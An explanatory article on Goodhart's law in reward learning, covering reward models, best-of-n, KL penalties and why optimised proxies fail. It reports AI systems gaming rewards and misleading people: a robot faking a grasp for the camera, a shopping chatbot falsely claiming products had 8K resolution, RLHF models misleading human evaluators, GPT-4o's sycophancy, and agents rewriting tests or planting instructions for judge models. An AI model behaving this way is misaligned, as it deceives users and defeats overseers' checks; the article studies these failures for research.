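# Goodhart's law in reward learning: how far a learned measure of human values can be optimised

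## What is a learned value function, and what does it mean to optimise one?

A learned value function is a model trained to score an AI system's outputs by how good people would find them. Developers use one when they can usually recognise what they want but cannot write it as a formula. They train the model on human judgements, then train or steer a second system to get high scores from it. The scores only approximate what people want, and Goodhart's law, an observation from 1970s monetary economics, predicts that the approximation will get worse as the second system is optimised more strongly for high scores. Researchers have measured how much optimisation learned value functions can withstand and have proved some results about that limit.

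Nobody has an equation for a good summary of a Reddit post, for example. Researchers long relied on ROUGE, an automatic score based on how much wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, called ROUGE a rough proxy for quality. They instead had people compare pairs of summaries and trained a model to predict the choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and that a quality like politeness has no single correct answer to copy.

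For language models, the learned value function is usually a reward model, which developers train on comparisons like these. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers actually want, which nobody can compute directly. In some experiments, researchers substitute a fixed model for the true reward and call that model's score the gold reward.

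### One training step of a reward model

A reward model is usually built from a language model. Stiennon and colleagues took one that they had trained to write summaries and added a final layer, so that the model takes a post and a candidate summary as input and outputs a single number, the score r.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Somebody asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

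The reward model scores both answers, and a formula turns the two scores into a probability that the first one wins. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the person chose:

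loss = −log P(chosen answer wins)

Suppose that, early in training, the reward model gives the Zuma answer 1 and the Ramaphosa answer 0 (invented numbers). The formula then gives Ramaphosa a 27% chance, and the loss is 1.31. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the Ramaphosa score relative to the Zuma score. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the formula assigned to the wrong answer, here 73%. Once the Ramaphosa answer leads by two points, the loss has dropped to 0.13 and that probability to 12%, so pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly hardly change it. Training repeats this over the whole dataset, which contained 64,832 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' work.

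The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers have to pick a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

The labels are also noisy. In the same project, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Bradley-Terry treats this disagreement as random noise around one underlying score for each answer. This assumption is convenient but doubtful where people disagree because they want different things.

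### Best-of-n, and how to measure optimisation

Optimising against a reward model means making a policy's outputs score higher on it. A policy is a system viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The policy before optimisation is called the reference policy.

Best-of-n is the simplest method. The developer draws n answers to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the top one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Lambert stresses in *Rejection Sampling* that this doesn't change the underlying model. He adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which use extra computation on a single query.

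Choosing the best of a thousand answers is clearly more optimisation than choosing the best of ten, but how much more? The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference policy's. For each output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

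KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ new(y) · log( new(y) / reference(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a reference policy answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the optimised policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. For a policy that always answers "yes", it is 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had said "yes" only once in a thousand times, the divergence for always saying it would be 6.9 nats, so making a rare output common produces a large KL divergence. The measure is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one. Swapping the two policies in the 90% example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

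For best-of-n there is a neat formula, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Rank all possible outputs by proxy reward and give each a percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lands below u only if every draw does, which has probability uⁿ, so outputs near percentile u become n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the new distribution gives

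KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The last figure is the largest that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reached in their experiments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Taking sixty times as many draws adds only about four nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, after researchers had treated it as exact for some years. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many draws one takes, the result can at most always produce the better output, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula already gives twice that at n = 10 and keeps increasing with n. It overestimates because the percentile argument ignores repeated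 draws of the same output. The paper also showed that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. For n = 60,000, every answer's probability must therefore be far below one in 3.6 billion. Long free-form answers can plausibly meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Best-of-n takes a lot of computation when n is large, because it generates n answers to every query. Reinforcement learning moves that computation into training and changes the policy's own parameters. In Stiennon and colleagues' set-up, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores the finished text, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy.

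Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began. So developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting, and train the policy to maximise

E[proxy reward] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where E means the average over the policy's outputs and β sets the price of each nat. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those that the reward model saw in training, where its scores have some human evidence behind them. Lambert, in *Regularization*, reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty of this sort as of 2026.

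The objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(proxy reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. In the earlier example, the reference policy answers "yes" and "no" equally often. If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0, the optimal policy answers "yes" 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99% of the time when β = 0.2. A small β therefore means strong optimisation pressure, the general term for how strongly a policy is optimised for the proxy.

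The same KL divergence from the starting policy corresponds to different proxy rewards under best-of-n and PPO. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO policies that had reached the same average proxy reward. Human labellers judged them about equally good, yet the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern and advised against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. KL divergence works well for measuring optimisation within one method, but the proxy reward reached is a better guide when comparing methods.

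In reinforcement learning, "value function" also means a prediction of how much reward is still to come from the present situation. Stiennon and colleagues' system had both a value function of this kind and a reward model. The reward model scored complete summaries, while PPO's value function estimated the final score part-way through the writing, which makes the training updates less noisy. The value function was initialised with the reward model's parameters, but it is a training aid that predicts the proxy reward, including the proxy's errors. The learned value function, in the sense of a model of what people value, is the reward model.

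### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, because certain measures of it had moved closely with national income and inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had targeted. He told a conference in Sydney that July that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first paper to refer to the law. In his encyclopaedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

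The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She was restating an idea she took from Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) records. The idea also predates Goodhart. Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. The paper argues that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more subject the indicator becomes to corruption and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor.

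Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that Goodhart's regularities could be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when economists collected the data. Similarly, a reward model's agreement with human judgement is real, but developers establish it on the outputs that people happened to compare, and optimisation then favours different ones. Campbell's officials respond to incentives, whereas best-of-n only sorts answers by their reward-model scores, which is enough to favour those the model overrates. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms by which optimising a measure can go wrong.

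Gao and colleagues use "overoptimisation" for the case where optimising the proxy further harms the true objective, typically after a period in which both improved. It is easy to mistake for overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that overfitting shows up when one applies the same measure to new data, whereas in overoptimisation the measure itself is wrong.

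Stiennon and colleagues found an error in their smaller reward model that shows how reward hacking differs from overfitting. They took summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three. A policy trained against that reward model could learn to add the question everywhere. The question would also raise its reward on new posts, so testing on new posts would not reveal the problem if the same reward model scored them. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that serves the true objective badly. Detecting it requires a person or another independent judge. Overfitting can still contribute when the reward model is trained, because a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons has more errors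 of this kind for a policy to find.

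## Where is human intent lost on the way to a machine objective?

A reward model can predict people's choices perfectly and still be a bad target, because the choices may not match what the people want. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. They want sound advice, but they have to judge the answer with whatever time and knowledge they have. They then click a thumbs-up or pick that answer over another, and the click records their preference but not the reason for it. The reward model is trained only on such clicks, and has to score answers that nobody has rated.

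Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities along this path: the true reward, the rating that people give under ordinary time limits, and the proxy reward that stands in for those ratings during training. If all three are on one scale, the proxy's error is a sum:

proxy reward − true reward = (proxy reward − human rating) + (human rating − true reward)

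More comparisons or a larger reward model can shrink the gap between the proxy and the ratings, but not the gap between the ratings and the true reward.

Suppose that 70% of people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, although the honest one would serve all of them better. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the flattering answer's reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A reward model that learns this gap fits the labels correctly, and ten times as many labels would only make its estimate of the gap more precise. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work in which Sharma and colleagues found a similar tendency in Anthropic's hh-rlhf comparison data, where evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that optimising against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness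 for agreement.

### Things the evaluator cannot see

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the tasks' reward functions. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair, typically within three to five seconds. A reward model fitted to these choices supplied the reward. On the robotics benchmarks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, so the clips evidently showed most of what mattered.

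OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Evaluators had trouble judging depth from the flat video. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, without changing the learning method. A better reward model wouldn't have helped, because even one that predicted the evaluators' approvals perfectly would have rewarded the fake grasp.

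Some things people care about are not visible in a video. The standard versions of the robotics benchmarks penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. An engineer who cared about motor wear could not have expressed this by comparing clips.

Raters also cannot see consequences that arrive after they give their rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from simulated customers at the end of the conversation. The chatbot had a table of product features that the customers could not see. The researchers scored a customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that missed the customer's requirement. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. As training went on, satisfaction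 rose and true utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

When the researchers instead showed evaluators a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating, true utility rose along with satisfaction. A language model played the customers and evaluators in training, so the result is weaker evidence about real shoppers, but a separate study with human participants also favoured the delayed ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements) became more frequent in a marketplace test.

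### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. They used two tasks where they could check correctness independently. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a suite averaging 34 tests.

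For the reading task, they trained against two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other was trained on general preference data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This was meant to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

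Then 35 freelancers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students, with ten minutes per program, judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose and the evaluators got worse at their job:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
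|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a right-or-wrong judgement is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the student evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programs had become harder to read, so the evaluators relied on their tests, which were too easy. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

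Wen and colleagues also found that the two-test rule predicted the students' verdicts better than actual correctness did. The rule correlated with the verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another, while correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. When they trained on actual correctness instead, as a control, the models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less.

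Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found from the code that the training pipeline cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and they estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage. When they reproduced the original pattern, in which proxy reward rose and accuracy fell, their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet proxy reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

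Chandna and colleagues report that the original team regarded the restricted information as part of the design, because real evaluators cannot check long documents either. That justifies withholding the passage from the reward model but not from the policy, which without it cannot learn to answer correctly and can gain reward only by arguing better. The reading results are therefore little evidence about a competently built RLHF system. The programming result is more reliable, although the pipeline also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and the reward came from a fixed rule rather than a learned model. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They do not dispute the general claim, and consider it clear that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead and that this has already happened in production systems trained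 on feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI documented one such episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

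In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a run without the thumbs data, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

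The update did well in offline evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user signals. This was a mistake because users' approval had also helped to train the model, so a bias in that approval could affect both the training and the test of whether it had worked. An independent check has to use evidence other than the same quick reactions.

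### Telling preferences from mistakes

In all of these cases, researchers could recognise the mistake because they knew something beyond the labels, such as where the robot's hand was or which programs worked. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learning system, however clever, could not work out what people want from their behaviour alone.

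They describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p represents how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and blunder. Together they produce the person's behaviour π:

p(R) = π

Even an observer who knows a person's behaviour π in every situation cannot recover the planner p and reward function R from that alone, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into exactly π. Suppose a user gives flattering answers a thumbs-up. They may want flattery and choose correctly, want nothing and click by reflex, or hate flattery and always choose the opposite of what they want. All three explanations predict the same clicks, so collecting more clicks cannot show which is right.

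Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour also generates it, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The silly explanations, such as "this person always does exactly what they want", come close to that minimum because each takes only a few extra lines of code once π is known. A sensible explanation needs much more detail, including, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

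A worse problem is that simplicity cannot separate a person's values from their exact opposite. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), which describes a person who wants the reverse of everything and pursues it backwards. Flipping both signs adds almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this, and also that the silly explanations are simple, for any programming language in which the few operations involved are short to write. Their claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture backed by argument. The sign result alone would make a system that relied on simplicity unsafe, since maximising −R is about as bad as an outcome can get.

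The authors write that this is "no reason for despair". People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Even fairly modest assumptions help a lot. The Bradley-Terry model allows for random errors but assumes that people choose the better answer more often than not, which rules out the person who does everything backwards. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance of a completely random response, because people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs.

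Under the right assumptions, errors can be informative. Somebody who never erred would reveal only which of two answers they valued more, while somebody who picks the better one 73% of the time also reveals, if Bradley-Terry is correct, that it scores one point higher. *Human irrationality* (2021) found more generally, in simulated decision problems, that an irrational person whose biases the system modelled correctly could convey more about their reward function than a perfectly rational person could. It also found that treating systematic bias as random noise could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping one's initial guess.

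Systems can also estimate some of the biases instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) simulated five kinds of biased demonstrator and generally did better by learning the bias than by assuming a wrong one, though assuming perfect rationality did better in some cases without noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fitted a single number for how rational a person is, which improved the system's inferences from comparisons made by simulated short-sighted people. It also points out that a bias may distort one type of feedback but not another, so a system could ask for the unaffected type.

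These replies show that the problem is tractable when someone supplies roughly the right kind of assumption. They are less reassuring about RLHF in practice. The experiments used simulated people whose true reward the researchers had chosen, so the researchers could check the answer. To correct for flattery, a developer would need to know how much people overrate agreeable answers. Comparisons between answers cannot supply that figure, so it has to come from another source, such as experts with more time, outcomes that people see later, or datasets designed to record considered values.

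### What gold-reward experiments leave out

In gold-reward experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, the model that stands in for the true reward also provides the training labels. This removes the gap between human rating and true reward, apart from any noise the researchers add. The remaining gap is between the labels and the reward model trained on them.

Christiano and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind alongside one with human labels, and comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the design omits. Their synthetic evaluator always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the robotics tasks, human labels were generally 50 to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones. On one of those tasks human labels did better than synthetic ones, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on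 human labels never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

So the omitted loss can be small when people can see what they are judging and their errors are mostly random, but it can be larger when their errors are systematic. For example, a gold model trained on human comparisons can inherit the evaluators' preference for answers that agree with them, and extra flattery would then raise its score as if it were a real improvement. The gold reward could keep rising even when the people it represents are already worse off.

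## Why does a good proxy get worse as it is optimised?

Every reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others. These errors do little harm before optimisation, because no output counts for much more than any other. Optimisation favours outputs that score high, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The harder developers optimise, the more this overrating can matter.

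Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. Regressional and extremal failures require only that someone keep the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds some threshold. Causal failures arise when someone changes the outputs instead of choosing among them. Adversarial failures involve another agent with its own goals. Garrabrant first set out the scheme in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and researchers still use it. For example, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it to distinguish harmless drift from optimisation deliberately aimed at the gap between proxy and goal.

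### Regressional: selecting noise along with quality

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent random noise Z. The output with the highest total will usually have a high true reward, but it will usually have had lucky noise as well. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of a high score is real. If X and Z are both normally distributed, an output with proxy reward p has an expected true reward of

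E[X | proxy = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the true reward contributes 80% of the proxy's variance, then on average 80% of an output's lead over the mean proxy score comes from higher true reward, and the rest comes from error in the proxy.

If the true reward and the noise each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the true reward accounts for half of the proxy's variance, and the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the winner has a proxy reward of about 4.6 and a true reward of about 2.3, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. A perfect reward model would have picked an output with a true reward of about 3.24. The noise removes about 30% of the possible improvement and makes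 the winner look twice as good as it is.

More selection still raises the winner's expected true reward, from 1.1 for best-of-10 to 2.3 for best-of-1,000 and about 3.0 for best-of-60,000. It can't fall, because the variance ratio is positive whenever the true reward varies. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the true reward, each extra proxy point would still add a tenth of a point of expected true reward. Gao and colleagues used this to rule out the formula as an explanation of their own results. Their gold reward rose and then fell, so either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or another mechanism was at work.

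Those assumptions matter. The proof covers a normally distributed true reward with noise that is either normal or confined to a narrow range, and heavy-tailed error can behave quite differently. Independence matters less. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to be correlated with the true reward while keeping both normal. The ratio becomes

(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2·Cov(X, Z))

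where Cov is the covariance. The top line is also the covariance between the true reward and the proxy. It is negative only if the proxy already pointed the wrong way before anyone optimised it.

The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this isn't Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect to begin with and is no worse at the top. That is right about the expected true reward, but the correlation between proxy and true reward does fall. In the equal-variance example, it is 0.71 over all outputs but only about 0.24 among outputs that score above 4.6. The proxy is then a poor guide to which of the top outputs is best, although they are all better than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign".

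*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional error is the easiest kind to correct, using Bayes' rule. In the example, that means halving every score, which corrects the developer's expectations but leaves the same output ranked first. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. With a true-reward variance of 1, an output that scores 4 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected true reward of 1. An output that scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.5 has an expected true reward of 2, so it is the better pick.

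### Extremal: leaving the range of the training data

The formula also assumes that errors follow the same pattern at every score. This assumption fails in extremal Goodhart, because optimisation reaches outputs unlike those in the training data, and the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds for them. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

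Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Suppose that the training answers run from 50 to 150 words and that longer ones are better. In truth (with invented numbers), an answer of L hundred words is worth L − 0.1L², which peaks at 500 words. A reward model that fits a straight line, 0.1 + 0.8L, is never wrong by more than 0.025 on answers like those in its training data. Outside that range it goes badly wrong:

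| Answer length | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 500 words | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 words | 8.1 | 0 |
| 1,200 words | 9.7 | −2.4 |

Testing the reward model on more answers of 50 to 150 words would not reveal the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this problem model insufficiency, because the learned relationship was a simplification that happened to work within the range of the data. They distinguish it from a change of regime, such as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for. A reward model that read only the first 2,000 tokens of an answer would have a similar limit, because later tokens could not affect the score.

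Garrabrant's post gives a case where the proxy fails because only some outputs are possible. Suppose the proxy and true reward are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, but their squares can't add up to more than 25 for any output. At a proxy reward of 3, the expected true reward is about 2.1. At 4.8, the true reward can't exceed 1.4, and at 5 it must be 0. Something like this could happen when an answer has a fixed length and phrases that the reward model scores highly leave less room for useful information.

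Gao and colleagues expected extremal failures to be the main reason their gold reward fell, but they ran no experiment that separated the mechanisms. They also saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

### Causal: rewarding what accompanies quality

A reward model that relies on length can misjudge answers even when their lengths are within the range of its training data. Suppose informative answers average 300 words and empty ones 100. People prefer the informative answers, so a reward model can predict their choices well from length alone. Length and quality go together here because having more to say makes an answer both longer and better. Padding an empty answer to 300 words makes it longer but no better, so a model that relies on length would score it too highly.

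Whether this does damage depends on how the developer optimises. Best-of-n keeps the longest answer that the reference policy wrote, which will probably be informative. Reinforcement learning can instead teach the policy to pad empty answers to 300 words, which raises the proxy reward just as much without helping readers. Garrabrant's post uses this difference to identify causal failures, which go away if one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise it. Gao and colleagues use the term "causal" more loosely and apply it to selection too, where they expect the failure to look much like regressional error.

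Language models have provided several examples since Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good one in AI. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports one from a production system in which a language model judged how well another model explained the defects it had found. An automatic search revised the second model's prompt so that it used the vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

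*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes similar evidence about length. Singhal and colleagues found that answers grew longer over successive rounds of training, and that optimising for length produced a large part of the gains from standard RLHF. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained to score individual reasoning steps gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

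An intervention can also make a proxy less accurate while improving what the proxy is meant to measure. For example, if length is a proxy for quality and developers train a policy to be more informative, both rise. Once every answer is informative, the remaining differences in length mostly reflect wordiness, so optimising further for length is useless or harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which a teacher trains general test-taking skills and scores on two tests become less correlated.

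Length is an example of two mechanisms, and real failures can mix them. A reader of the scaling-laws paper doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly. Gao, posting as leogao, replied that one part of regressional error can be separated cleanly but the rest is "a bit blurry".

### Adversarial: acting on the measure

Unlike the earlier cases, adversarial Goodhart requires someone who is trying to defeat the measure. Suppose a reward model overrates answers with many citations, and a seller finds out. The seller publishes heavily cited web pages that praise its product, and a chatbot's search tool retrieves them. The candidate answers with the most citations now also tend to recommend the product, so best-of-n favours answers that recommend it. The seller has achieved this without changing the chatbot or the reward model. Manheim and Garrabrant name this pattern after Campbell, and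 define it as an agent who knows the measure arranging for its errors to coincide with the agent's own goal.

They also describe failures in which the regulator creates the adversary by offering an incentive. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A proxy reward resembles such a bounty, and a sufficiently capable policy could collect it by manipulating the measure itself. Wang and colleagues mention outputs that contain instructions aimed at a judging model, and agents that rewrite the software tests they are supposed to pass. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. Present-day agents are capable enough for that warning to apply.

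*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is very broad and, unlike the others, defined by agents rather than statistics. Manheim replied that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, an adversary makes the existing ways for proxy and goal to diverge much more likely, but adds no new ones. One reason, given in Garrabrant's post, is that few outputs have extreme proxy values, so an adversary needs to tamper with only a few.

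### How a rare bad output takes over

A small example shows how a proxy can look excellent beforehand and still fail. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, imagines a policy with only three possible outputs. Their true reward is the probability that a user would find them acceptable. The proxy is 60% true reward and 40% a spurious feature:

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
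|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.88 over the reference policy's outputs. When two different outputs are drawn at random, the proxy gives the better one a higher score 92% of the time. Its errors all involve the bad output, which the reference policy hardly ever produces.

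With a KL penalty, the optimal policy again weights each output by exp(proxy reward/β). At β = 0.1, which is weak pressure here, the good output's proxy lead of 0.14 over the mediocre one multiplies its probability relative to the mediocre one by exp(1.4), or about 4. The bad output's lead of 0.02 over the good one multiplies its probability relative to the good one by only exp(0.2), or about 1.2. At β = 0.005, the same 0.02 lead multiplies it by exp(4), or about 55, which is enough to overcome the bad output's rarity.

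| Setting | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.2 |
| β = 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.7 |
| β = 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.3 |
| β → 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.9 |

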